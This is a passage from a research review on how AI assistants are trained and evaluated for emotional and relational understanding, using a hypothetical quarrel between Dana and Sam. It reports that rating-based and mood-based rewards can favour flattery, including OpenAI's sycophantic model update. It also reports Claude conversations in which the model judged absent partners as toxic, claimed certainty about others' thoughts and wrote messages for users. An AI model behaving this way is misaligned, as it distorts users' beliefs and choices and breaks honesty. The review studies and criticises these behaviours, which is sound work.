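where *m* is the score from the main reward, *a* is the chance that the user approves and *w* is the weight on approval. An honest reply has *m* = 3 and *a* = 0.6, and a flattering one has *m* = 2 and *a* = 0.9 (the numbers are invented). With *w* = 2, the honest reply wins by 4.2 to 3.8. With *w* = 5, the flattering reply wins by 6.5 to 6.0, although the main reward still prefers the honest one.

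OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI restored the earlier version and said it would add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

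Ratings can still help developers find, for example, replies that leave people feeling dismissed. But they are a poor guide to whether a reply was true or good for the person, and users tend to give higher ratings to conversations that could disempower them.

### Rewards from a simulated user's mood

A rating usually covers one reply, while a person's mood can change over a whole conversation. Researchers have therefore tried rewarding models for improving the mood of a simulated user. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did this with 500 invented scenarios on topics such as academic stress and conflicts with other people:

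1. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, plays a user with a personality, a situation, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.
2. The model in training replies.
3. The simulator works out how the reply would make this user feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes the user's next message.
4. They continue until the user's goal is met, the score falls to zero or they reach ten turns.
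5. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation, and training makes replies from high-scoring conversations more likely.

Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 13.3 out of 100 on a test with similar simulated users. The best trained version averaged 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, while the model's score on a mathematics test hardly changed.

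DeepSeek-V3, not real people, played the user in both the training and these tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through set reasoning steps, but this is weaker verification than in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They also cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. This supports using the scores to measure empathy but doesn't show that the replies are true.

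The instructions used in training also differ sharply from the constitution. They tell the model to improve its friend's mood or become closer to the friend, and do not mention accuracy or the friend's other relationships. During training, praise became much more common and advice remained rare. Replies classed as "deep empathy" became about eight times as frequent in the best version, but that class includes agreeing with the user's view as well as recognising what the user has left unsaid. Wang and colleagues interpret the change as a move towards genuine empathy. Some of it probably is, but a model that was becoming more sycophantic would change in much the same way.

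The researchers also tried a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer of the model's approaches. Training with this user led to a lower score, 66.4 instead of 79.2. The model trained with the easier user did better even when tested with the demanding one, scoring 59.6 to the other model's 44.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved users give a model too little feedback to learn from. If so, this method may have trouble teaching a model to help someone like Dana, who says only that she is not upset.

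### Adding appraisals and a check on facts

*EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with rewards based on more than the user's mood. Before replying, the model reasons in a fixed sequence based on appraisal theory. It lists the facts and the user's likely needs, uses both to infer how the user appraises the situation, infers an emotion from those appraisals, and then chooses a strategy. For Dana, the facts would include the three-hour silence, the need might be reassurance, and the strategy would depend on whether the inferred appraisals pointed to anger or fear.

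The model first learned this structure from dialogues with added emotional knowledge and from examples written by GPT-5 mini. Zhang and colleagues then trained it in simulated conversations of up to eight turns:

1. GPT-5 mini plays the user and sends a message.
2. The model produces four candidate replies.
3. For each one, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotional state.
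4. GPT-5 mini, now acting as an LLM judge, scores whether the reply is consistent with the facts in the conversation, whether the reasoning holds together and whether the predicted reaction is plausible. It deducts points for unnecessary reasoning.
5. The improvement in the user's predicted emotional state over the whole conversation adds to the reward.
6. Training makes replies more likely if they score above the average of their group.

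Because of the last step, only relative scores matter. If all four candidates flatter Dana, the one that pleases the simulated user most can still score highest.

After training, the model brought 92.1% of emotional-support conversations to a satisfactory resolution, compared with 88.7% for the baseline, Qwen3-8B, and 91.1% for a version trained with RLVER's method. Successful conversations took an average of 1.87 turns, down from the baseline's 3.03. The model's replies scored 4.92 out of 5 for suitability and empathy, compared with 3.84 for the baseline and 4.10 for the RLVER version. Its factual accuracy rose from the baseline's 73.4% to 80.3%, which suggests that training for emotional support need not make a model less accurate, at least when the reward also covers facts.

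Language models played the users and gave all these scores. The only human evidence comes from a small internal check, in which people ranked the systems without knowing which model had produced each conversation. Over 100 scenarios, EmoLLM's average rank among three systems was about 1.5, and the baseline's was about 2.5.

### What emotional gain per turn leaves out

Zhang and colleagues also report emotional gain per turn. If *e*₀ is the user's predicted emotional state at the start, *e*ₜ is the state at the end, and *T* is the number of replies from the assistant, then

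gain per turn = (*e*ₜ − *e*₀) / *T*

Both states are on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose an assistant agrees that Sam is cruel and tells Dana she deserves better, and her predicted state rises from 1 to 5 in two turns. The gain per turn is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. Another assistant asks what happened after the last argument and suggests that Sam may have fallen asleep. Her predicted state rises from 1 to 3 in four turns, a gain of (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 per turn.

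The flattering conversation scores four times as high whether Sam was punishing her or asleep, because the formula includes nothing about Sam. In a simulation, there may be no fact about why Sam was silent unless someone wrote one into the scenario, so nothing would contradict a comforting claim about him.

Dividing by the number of turns also penalises longer conversations. A conversation that takes Dana from 1 to 4 in four turns scores 0.75, while one that takes her from 1 to 3 in two turns scores 1, although she ends up feeling better after the first. And if she starts at 4, no conversation can raise her by more than one point.

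Zhang and colleagues use this measure, along with several others, to evaluate EmoLLM. The training reward combines the total improvement, not divided by the number of turns, with the judge's other scores. The judge should mark down an unsupported claim that Sam stayed silent to hurt Dana, but it cannot detect a false claim that fits everything Dana has written. As with OpenAI's ratings, the result also depends on how much weight the developers give to mood.

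### Learning from a state the assistant cannot see

Simulation can also produce example replies without rewarding an improvement in mood. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, start from the problem that real conversations don't record what the user was thinking. In their simulations, the user's state is known because a model generates it:

1. The simulator chooses a personality and a situation, such as a bereavement.
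2. Before each message, it updates a record of the user's goals, values, trust in the assistant, mood and current concerns.
3. It writes the user's message from that record.
4. A second assistant, called the Oracle, reads both the record and the conversation, and writes a reply.
5. Automatic checks remove inconsistent conversations.
6. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the Oracle's replies, showing it the conversation but not the record.

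The researchers also trained the student model on questions and answers about the simulated users. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate at writing replies that followed a user's earlier preferences rose from 23.4% to 56.8%, compared with 90.8% for GPT-5 mini. On stories that test whether a model can work out what a character believes, Qwen's score rose from 31.0% to 44.0%, while the score of another small model, OLMo, fell by 8.2 points after the same training.

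Human annotators checked 1,240 of the simulated conversations and judged 98% of them coherent and consistent with the simulated state. But the main tests used existing benchmarks without real users, and none measured how well the student model responds to someone's feelings. The results show that a model can learn from simulated states to use what people have told it, but it is still unclear whether those states help with what people don't say about their feelings.

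There is also a problem with learning from a teacher that knows more than the student. If *x* is the conversation, *s* is the hidden state and *y* is the reply, the student learns to approximate

*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

This averages the Oracle's replies over all the states that could produce the same conversation. Suppose that in 70% of simulations with a message exactly like Dana's the user is hurt, and in 30% she is fine. The Oracle comforts her when she is hurt and drops the subject when she is fine. A student that copied this perfectly would comfort 70% of such users, chosen at random, and drop the subject with the other 30%. Its reply would suit the user 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while comforting everyone would suit the user 70% of the time.

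Asking Dana how she feels could work better than either, but the Oracle already has this information, so its replies may include too few such questions. Wang and colleagues call for future work on how to find out real users' intentions.

### Reactions during a reply

All these methods shape a model before it talks to Dana. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) instead changes a reply while the person is reading it. A webcam films the user's face, and software estimates the probabilities of seven expressions, including happiness, anger and neutral. Aura converts these into estimates of whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and combines them with its earlier estimates so that one odd expression doesn't change the reply. It continues as before or switches to one of five styles, such as giving an example, simplifying or acknowledging frustration. A switch takes effect at the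 end of a sentence.

The user's reactions guide the current reply but do not train the model. Schuchert and Holz used 24,929 sessions generated by GPT-4o to set up the rules for choosing a style, and they also trained the styles on synthetic examples. Real people took part only in the evaluation, where 20 participants, mostly students, used Aura, GPT-4o and an unmodified Llama 3 to learn distinctions in subjects such as statistics and typography.

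Participants spent an average of 73 seconds per task interacting with Aura, compared with 93 for GPT-4o and 100 for Llama 3, and 11 of the 20 ranked Aura first. They also rated their understanding from 1 to 7 before and after each task. The researchers divided each improvement by the largest one possible, so going from 3 to 5, a gain of 2 points out of a possible 4, counts as 0.5. The average was 0.59 for Aura, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Llama 3. The difference between Aura and Llama 3 was statistically significant when tested on its own, but the difference across all three systems was not. Accuracy on the questions that followed was almost the same for all three, at 89% to 90%, so Aura's clearest benefit was speed.

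Even that benefit may not come from reading faces, since summaries and simpler wording could save time whatever the user's expression. The study did not compare Aura with a version that changed style at random or at fixed times. Schuchert and Holz also treat faces as imperfect evidence of what people feel, citing a review by Barrett and colleagues.

An emotional conversation would be a harder test. If Dana frowned when she read that Sam might have fallen asleep, she could be confused, annoyed with the assistant or starting to doubt her explanation. Aura has no category for that kind of doubt, and if it classed the frown as frustration, it might soothe her just as she was reconsidering.

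## Why is emotional and relational understanding hard to evaluate?

To test whether an assistant has understood Dana, an evaluator needs a correct answer to compare with the assistant's. Evaluators have taken that answer from self-reports, other people's labels, simulated users, and how people are doing weeks later. A score means little unless the reader knows which of these the evaluator used.

### When readers supply the answer

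Most text datasets for training and testing emotion recognition treat readers' labels as correct. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the writers' own. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year and selected the emotions each post expressed from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post from the same list. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these.

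| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that the author also chose | Share of the author's labels that they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These figures are averages across the emotions. The models found more of the emotions the authors reported than similar people did, but the models' labels were no more likely to be right. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

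Li and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa for each emotion, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose an author and a reader each mark 20 of 100 posts as sad, with only 8 posts in common. They also agree on the 68 posts that neither marked, so their raw agreement, *p*, is 0.76. But two people marking 20% of posts at random would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. In the study, κ ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion and on whether people or models labelled the posts.

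Readers did best when the author named the feeling or wrote something like "thank you". They did badly on a post introducing a pet dove, which the author had labelled as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that looked emotional.

The models generally agreed with each other more than the human readers did. If an evaluator used the majority view of several models as the answer key, the key would therefore be consistent, but it would often contradict the authors. A new model could score well by making the same mistakes.

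### What a self-report can settle

The authors' labels are better evidence of what they felt because the authors knew things the post left out, such as how long they had wanted a dove. But Li and colleagues suspected that some labels were careless and had no way to check them. They also asked which emotions a post expressed, which may differ from what its author felt, and some authors were answering months later. AttuneBench avoided much of that delay by having people tag their feelings during the conversation.

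Self-reports are much weaker evidence of what causes a feeling than of the feeling itself. If Dana says she is irritable because Sam keeps ignoring her, she is reporting a feeling and proposing an explanation for it. Suppose she rates her mood every evening for two weeks, and she is irritable on six of the seven evenings when Sam doesn't answer and on six of the seven when he does. She would be right about being irritable, but Sam's silence would probably not be the main reason. An assistant that repeated her explanation would match her self-report but could still be wrong about the cause.

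Observer labels can still help compare groups. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to check conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations containing such cues. This is some evidence that the labels reflect real differences between users, but the researchers had validated the check for each cue on only a small set of examples, and they caution against relying on these checks to describe individual conversations precisely.

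### When a simulated user supplies the answer

Long conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers test emotional support on simulated users. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong et al., 2025) describes ETrajEval, a test in which GPT-4o plays someone in distress for more than 40 turns. In some conversations, something upsetting also happens to the simulated user. For example, someone who regrets past choices might meet more successful relatives at a family gathering. The tested model is not told about this event and has to infer it from what the user writes next.

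After each turn, another model estimates how positive the user's message is. ETrajEval divides this scale into a series of emotional states and treats the conversation as a first-order Markov process, which means that the next state depends only on the current one:

*P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, …, *s*₀) = *P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose there are three states, 1 for low, 2 for neutral and 3 for good, and a simulated Dana goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. ETrajEval would summarise her conversation with three measures:

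- **Baseline Emotional Level** is her average state after the assistant's replies: (2 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 2.
- **Emotional Trajectory Volatility** compares rises with falls. If *m*ᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, it adds up *ω*ᵢ · (*j* − *i*) · (*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼᵢ) for every pair in which *j* is the better state. The weight *ω*ᵢ is larger for worse starting states. Dana always rose from 1 to 2, but from 2 she fell once and rose once. With weights of 1 for the low state and 0.5 for the neutral one, the total is 1 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.75. Despite the name, a higher score is better.
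- **Emotional Centroid Position** is a pair of numbers, her average state before a reply and her average state after one. Here they are (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5 and 2.

The last measure adds less than it seems to if its probabilities come directly from counting the moves in a conversation. Its second number then equals the Baseline Emotional Level, and the difference between its two numbers equals the emotional gain per turn, here (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, because the states in between cancel out. The measure therefore misses the same information about Sam.

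The Markov assumption also leaves out history. It treats Dana the same way after a recovery from despair as after a calm evening, although Dana may be much easier to upset in the first case. Tan and colleagues adjusted their emotion estimates for stable influences such as personality, but this improved accuracy by less than three percentage points.

They checked those estimates against three expert annotators, who labelled turns in existing dialogues as positive or negative. Agreement was about 90% in English and 75% in Chinese. The annotators were also outside observers, so the check could not show whether the estimates or the labels matched what a speaker felt. The lower agreement in Chinese also complicates a main finding, that most models kept users in a better mood in English than in Chinese. If the Chinese estimates are too negative, that would account for some of the gap.

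Tan and colleagues found that diverting the simulated user's attention was the fastest way to improve its mood, in both languages. This may well be true of people, but it means an assistant might earn a higher mood score for getting Dana to talk about a television series than for helping her decide what to say to Sam.

### When the test shares the model's assumptions

GPT-4o played the user in ETrajEval, and a version of GPT-4o was also among the 18 models tested. In English, the tested version came second on both the simulated user's average mood and the measure of how that mood rose and fell. It may have earned that rank, but the simulated user could also have responded best to the kind of comfort that its own model tends to give.

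A high score against a simulation can hide many errors about real people. Suppose a model names the simulated user's emotion correctly in 90 of 100 cases, but the simulated user's emotion matches that of the real person it represents in only 70. The model is then right about the person in between 60 and 80 cases:

- **The lowest figure is 60.** The model disagrees with the simulation in 10 cases. If all 10 are among the 70 where the simulation is accurate, the model is right in only 60 of those. In the other 30, it agrees with a simulation that is wrong, so it is wrong too.
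- **The highest figure is 80.** If all 10 disagreements are among the 30 cases where the simulation is wrong, the model is right in all 70 accurate cases. It might also name the person's real emotion in each of those 10. In the remaining 20, it repeats the simulation's mistake.

If the model's disagreements were unrelated to the simulation's errors, about 3 of the 10 would fall among the 30 inaccurate cases, and the model would be right about the person in 63 to 66 cases. Shared assumptions lower that number towards 60. For example, if the simulator and the tested model both assume that an unanswered message makes people angry, they will agree with each other and be wrong about everyone who was actually worried.

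The test can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that was right about all 100 people would match the simulation in only 70 cases, so it would rank below the model that scored 90. Evaluators cannot detect this error without asking real people.

Simulated users may also be less varied than real ones. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) compared how emotions developed in real and machine-written sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour. Changes in valence, or how positive or negative an emotion is, had an average correlation of 0.02 between pairs of real clients and 0.22 between pairs of simulated ones. Real sessions differ so much that a simulated one could not be expected to match any of them closely. Both correlations are low, but if simulated clients are more alike, a test with a hundred of them covers fewer kinds of people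 than a test with a hundred real clients.

Human judges can help with part of this problem, since experts may notice bad advice that an LLM judge misses. In *EmoTrace* (2026), four psychology experts and six graduate students scored the leading models' conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, which played people seeking support. The judges still couldn't tell whether the advice would have helped, because no real person received it.

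### Tracking empathy turn by turn

In *Turn-by-Turn Behavior Monitoring in LM-Guided Psychotherapy*, Chedalla, Ali and colleagues (2025) also tried to measure empathy as a conversation unfolds. They used 19 emotional-support conversations between people and 17 machine-written customer-service conversations, which they showed to Llama 3.3 70B one turn at a time. After every turn, the model answered a 33-question self-report test of emotional intelligence 12 times, to average out random variation.

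The scores varied much more from turn to turn in the support conversations (standard deviation 13.2 points) than in customer service (4.0). They tended to rise after reassurance, practical plans or thanks, and to fall when the person seeking help was cynical about other people. Chedalla and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is a valid indicator of empathetic behaviour.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Llama read other people's conversations, so its answers show how the text affected its self-description, not how well it would have replied. Nobody measured how the people seeking help felt, either. If a user's cynicism lowers the score, a supporter who handles a difficult person well could look less empathetic than one who exchanges pleasantries with an easy one. The method might still be useful as a warning that a model's behaviour is about to change, if someone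 showed that the score drops before replies get worse.

### When people feel understood but are no better off

Even if an assistant reads Dana's feelings correctly and she agrees that it has, the conversation may not help her. Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether such conversations help. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two such studies, summarised in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

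Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, that asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed the trial.

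The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

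People who used ChatGPT for longer had worse results on all four outcomes. Heavy use could be harmful, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this does not account for events during the month.

Random assignment gives a better basis for comparing the groups. After adjusting for the time people spent, voice users were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users, though the differences were small. But this adjustment weakens the comparison, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, while users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Comparing people who each spent ten minutes a day may therefore mean comparing unusually keen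 text users with more typical voice users.

The trial's results are also a reason not to judge an assistant by how empathetic it sounds. An automated classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. But for the same amount of time spent, text had the worst outcomes of the three on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. The neutral voice was not reliably better either, because at longer daily use it did worse than text on socialising and problematic use.

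The other study, by Phang and colleagues, examined ordinary use of ChatGPT by running their classifiers on more than three million conversations and collecting 4,076 survey responses. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could hide serious harm, or real benefit, to that small group. The researchers also lacked information about users' lives, so if Dana wrote about loneliness increasingly often, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had contributed or Sam had moved out.

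### Newer trials

A larger trial more clearly separates feeling understood from being helped. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less inclined to build a relationship with its user. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm, told users about itself and claimed to have feelings. For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one version every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

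On scales from 0 to 100, users of the relationship-seeking versions felt about 10 points more understood than users of the relationship-avoiding ones and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. But they did not find the model more helpful, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so a developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like them later.

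Kirk and colleagues set the model's behaviour and randomly assigned people to it, so their study is good evidence that such behaviour makes people feel understood. They found no benefit among people who agreed to talk about assigned topics for a month, but this may not apply to someone who seeks out an assistant in a crisis.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Dana's situation. In this trial, 992 people discussed relationship topics with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about them. How competent and useful participants found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. An evaluator who tested only a personalised assistant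 might have credited the personalisation with changes that also happened without it. The trial measured attitudes and behaviour towards AI and human advice, but five days is too short to learn whether the advice improved anyone's relationship.

Longer studies have had trouble keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, through reduced contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers. Since people chose how much to use the service, other differences between heavier and lighter users might also explain the result.

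### What a stronger test would need

These studies differ in what they compared and when they last questioned people, which limits what each can establish.

| Study | Main comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Types of chatbot and conversation | End of four weeks' use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder models, and one conversation against daily use | About a month after the start |
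| Akbulut and colleagues | Personalised and unpersonalised models | End of the fifth day |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Users with different amounts of use | About a year after the start |

A stronger test of whether an assistant understands couples like Dana and Sam would need both partners to agree to take part. After a quarrel, each would privately report what they felt and what happened. The assistant would hear only one side, as it usually does, and estimate both partners' feelings. Evaluators could then compare its estimates with each partner's own report, and check its claims about events against the facts that appear in both accounts. Where the accounts conflicted, the assistant would often be unable to tell what happened, and the scoring should reward it for saying so.

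Measuring whether the assistant helped would require a comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, compared people who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, with people who played word games. For Dana, a more demanding comparison would be writing privately about the quarrel for the same amount of time, because writing might help her too. Suppose satisfaction on a seven-point scale rises by 0.5 among couples with the assistant and by 0.4 among couples who write. The assistant's estimated benefit over writing is then 0.1, and most of the improvement would have happened without it. Couples often join such a study at a bad time, and some would recover anyway.

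Evaluators should assign both partners in a couple to the same group, since advice to one also affects the other. They should report the partners' results separately as well as together, because an average can hide important changes. If one partner's satisfaction rises by one point and the other's falls by one, the couple's average stays the same.

Follow-up should continue after people stop using the assistant. The Replika study did this with a survey four weeks after its final interview. Dana could feel good about a reply at midnight that leads to a worse argument at the weekend, or be annoyed by one that turns out to be useful. Evaluators should not automatically count a breakup as a failure, because some people are better off leaving. They would have to ask each person how they were doing and whether they still endorsed the decisions they had made with the assistant's help. They would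 also need to follow up with people who left the study, who may be the ones the assistant harmed.

Such a test would be expensive, and researchers would have to exclude couples with partner violence, as the ASIDE study did. Those couples include some of the people who most need an assistant to be right. Researchers would learn little from a good result about how the assistant handles a message from someone who is afraid of the person they live with.

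## How can a system impose its own interpretation on a person's life?

A wrong guess about Sam does little harm as long as Dana treats it as a guess, but it can do much more if she believes it. She could start a conversation thinking Sam had been rude and end it thinking he is a manipulator, without learning any new facts about him.

### From a guess to a decision

This change can happen in four steps:

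1. The assistant names a motive or a type of person. Dana asks why Sam didn't answer, and it replies that some people use silence to punish their partners.
2. Dana supplies details that fit. She remembers that Sam left a party early in March and once forgot her birthday, neither of which had struck her as a punishment at the time.
3. The assistant grows more certain. It now has three examples, so it tells her that Sam is emotionally manipulative.
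4. Dana acts on this. She sends Sam a message accusing him of manipulation, or she stops telling him when he has hurt her.

The label works like a leading question by suggesting what Dana should look for. The party and the birthday are weak evidence because she picked them to fit the label. Her accusation may even produce another example, since Sam could easily go quiet after reading it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found much of this sequence in real conversations with Claude. The beliefs that conversations could have distorted were most often about what another person thought or felt. The risk came more often from Claude agreeing with a suspicion the user already had, or being far too precise about something it couldn't know, than from invented facts, which were rare. In one group of conversations, users asked about glances, emoji and the timing of texts.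 Claude told them that the other person loved them, gave percentages for how things would turn out and wrote out what the other person was supposedly thinking. It did not suggest asking the person. In most conversations with potentially distorted beliefs, the problem got worse over time.

### How common is it?

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. It is seldom clear from a transcript whether any of this has happened, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the possibility that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about an illness. That control creates the potential for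 disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it.

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. To protect users' privacy, a language model also summarised groups of similar conversations, so the phrases quoted from them below are illustrative and may not be anyone's exact words.

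| Kind of potential | What could happen | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The assistant's moral judgments replace the user's | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The assistant makes choices or writes messages that don't fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

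These rates, most of them approximate, come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The rates for severe cases are low, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion.

The potential was also concentrated in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%). The figure was about 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since people fixing a program rarely ask for a moral judgment or an opinion of their spouse. The difference also means that the average over all conversations greatly understates the risk in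 one like Dana's.

Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Conversations more often had the potential to disempower users when those users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or treating it as an authority. These are correlations, and someone in a crisis may have more reason both to depend on an assistant and to ask it what to do.

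### Verdicts on people who are absent

Claude most often risked distorting a value judgment by judging someone's character. In one group of conversations about romance, it called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told users "you must leave" or "block them". In another, it described users' spouses as "emotionally dead" and the people they were having affairs with as "soul connections". Users generally asked for these verdicts, with questions like "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed them.

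A word like "toxic" combines a claim about what Sam does with a judgment about whether Dana should put up with it. Claude could not check the claim because it had only Dana's account. The judgment depends on what Dana values. Even if Sam did stay silent on purpose, she might think a marriage should survive worse, or see his silence as a good reason to leave. An assistant that calls him toxic makes that judgment for her without asking what she thinks a partner owes her.

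Claude also wrote people's messages for them. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say before almost every message to someone they were interested in. Claude gave them complete texts with emoji, along with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and they sent the texts with few or no changes. In about 50 other cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and often regretted it immediately. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

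Help with wording isn't harmful in itself. If Dana knows what she wants to tell Sam but not how to say it, a draft may express her view better than she could. The risk is greater when she hasn't decided what she wants to say, because the system will then choose for her when it writes the draft.

### Potential is not harm

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found about 720 (0.048%) in which users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, and about 270 (0.018%) in which users had acted against their own values. They found no cases of distorted value judgments, but these would be hard to see in a transcript.

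Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound. They could see only what was in each conversation, so if Dana sent a message and regretted it the next day, they would count her only if she returned to the same conversation and said so. They also could not link one person's conversations, so they would have missed a view of Sam that Claude reinforced a little in a new conversation each week.

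Errors by the rating model could make the figures too high or too low. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations. They matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of how often the model wrongly rated an ordinary conversation as severe, because the researchers had deliberately included many conversations that looked severe. Even rare mistakes would matter, since the model found severe potential for reality distortion in only about 1,140 conversations. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1 in every 3,000 conversations in the sample, 500 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The initial screening could instead make the figures too low, because in a separate test it discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

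The rating model also could not verify what a user's partner was like. Under its instructions, high confidence about another person's hidden thoughts counts as distortion, whether or not the claim is true. In one of the instructions' examples of severe distortion, a user thinks her husband is poisoning her, and the assistant calls her concerns alarming and encourages her to leave immediately. The assistant has no proof, but she might be right. The ratings therefore measure whether Claude went beyond its evidence. That is reasonable to measure, but some of the users Claude agreed with were probably right about their partners.

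### Users rated these conversations more highly

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, and these users often said they regretted it. The share stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, which makes sense because people who believe something false don't know that it is false.

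These ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for a verdict may be more likely to press thumbs-up. Even so, training on such ratings could encourage these conversations, much as it helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, with 32 candidate replies to each. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest made little difference to how often they were disempowering. The model's scores therefore did not reflect users' apparent preference for such replies, but they did not counteract it either.

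In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. This could be because of new models, people becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in who left ratings, but the study's data can't separate these explanations.

### How agreement affects a quarrel

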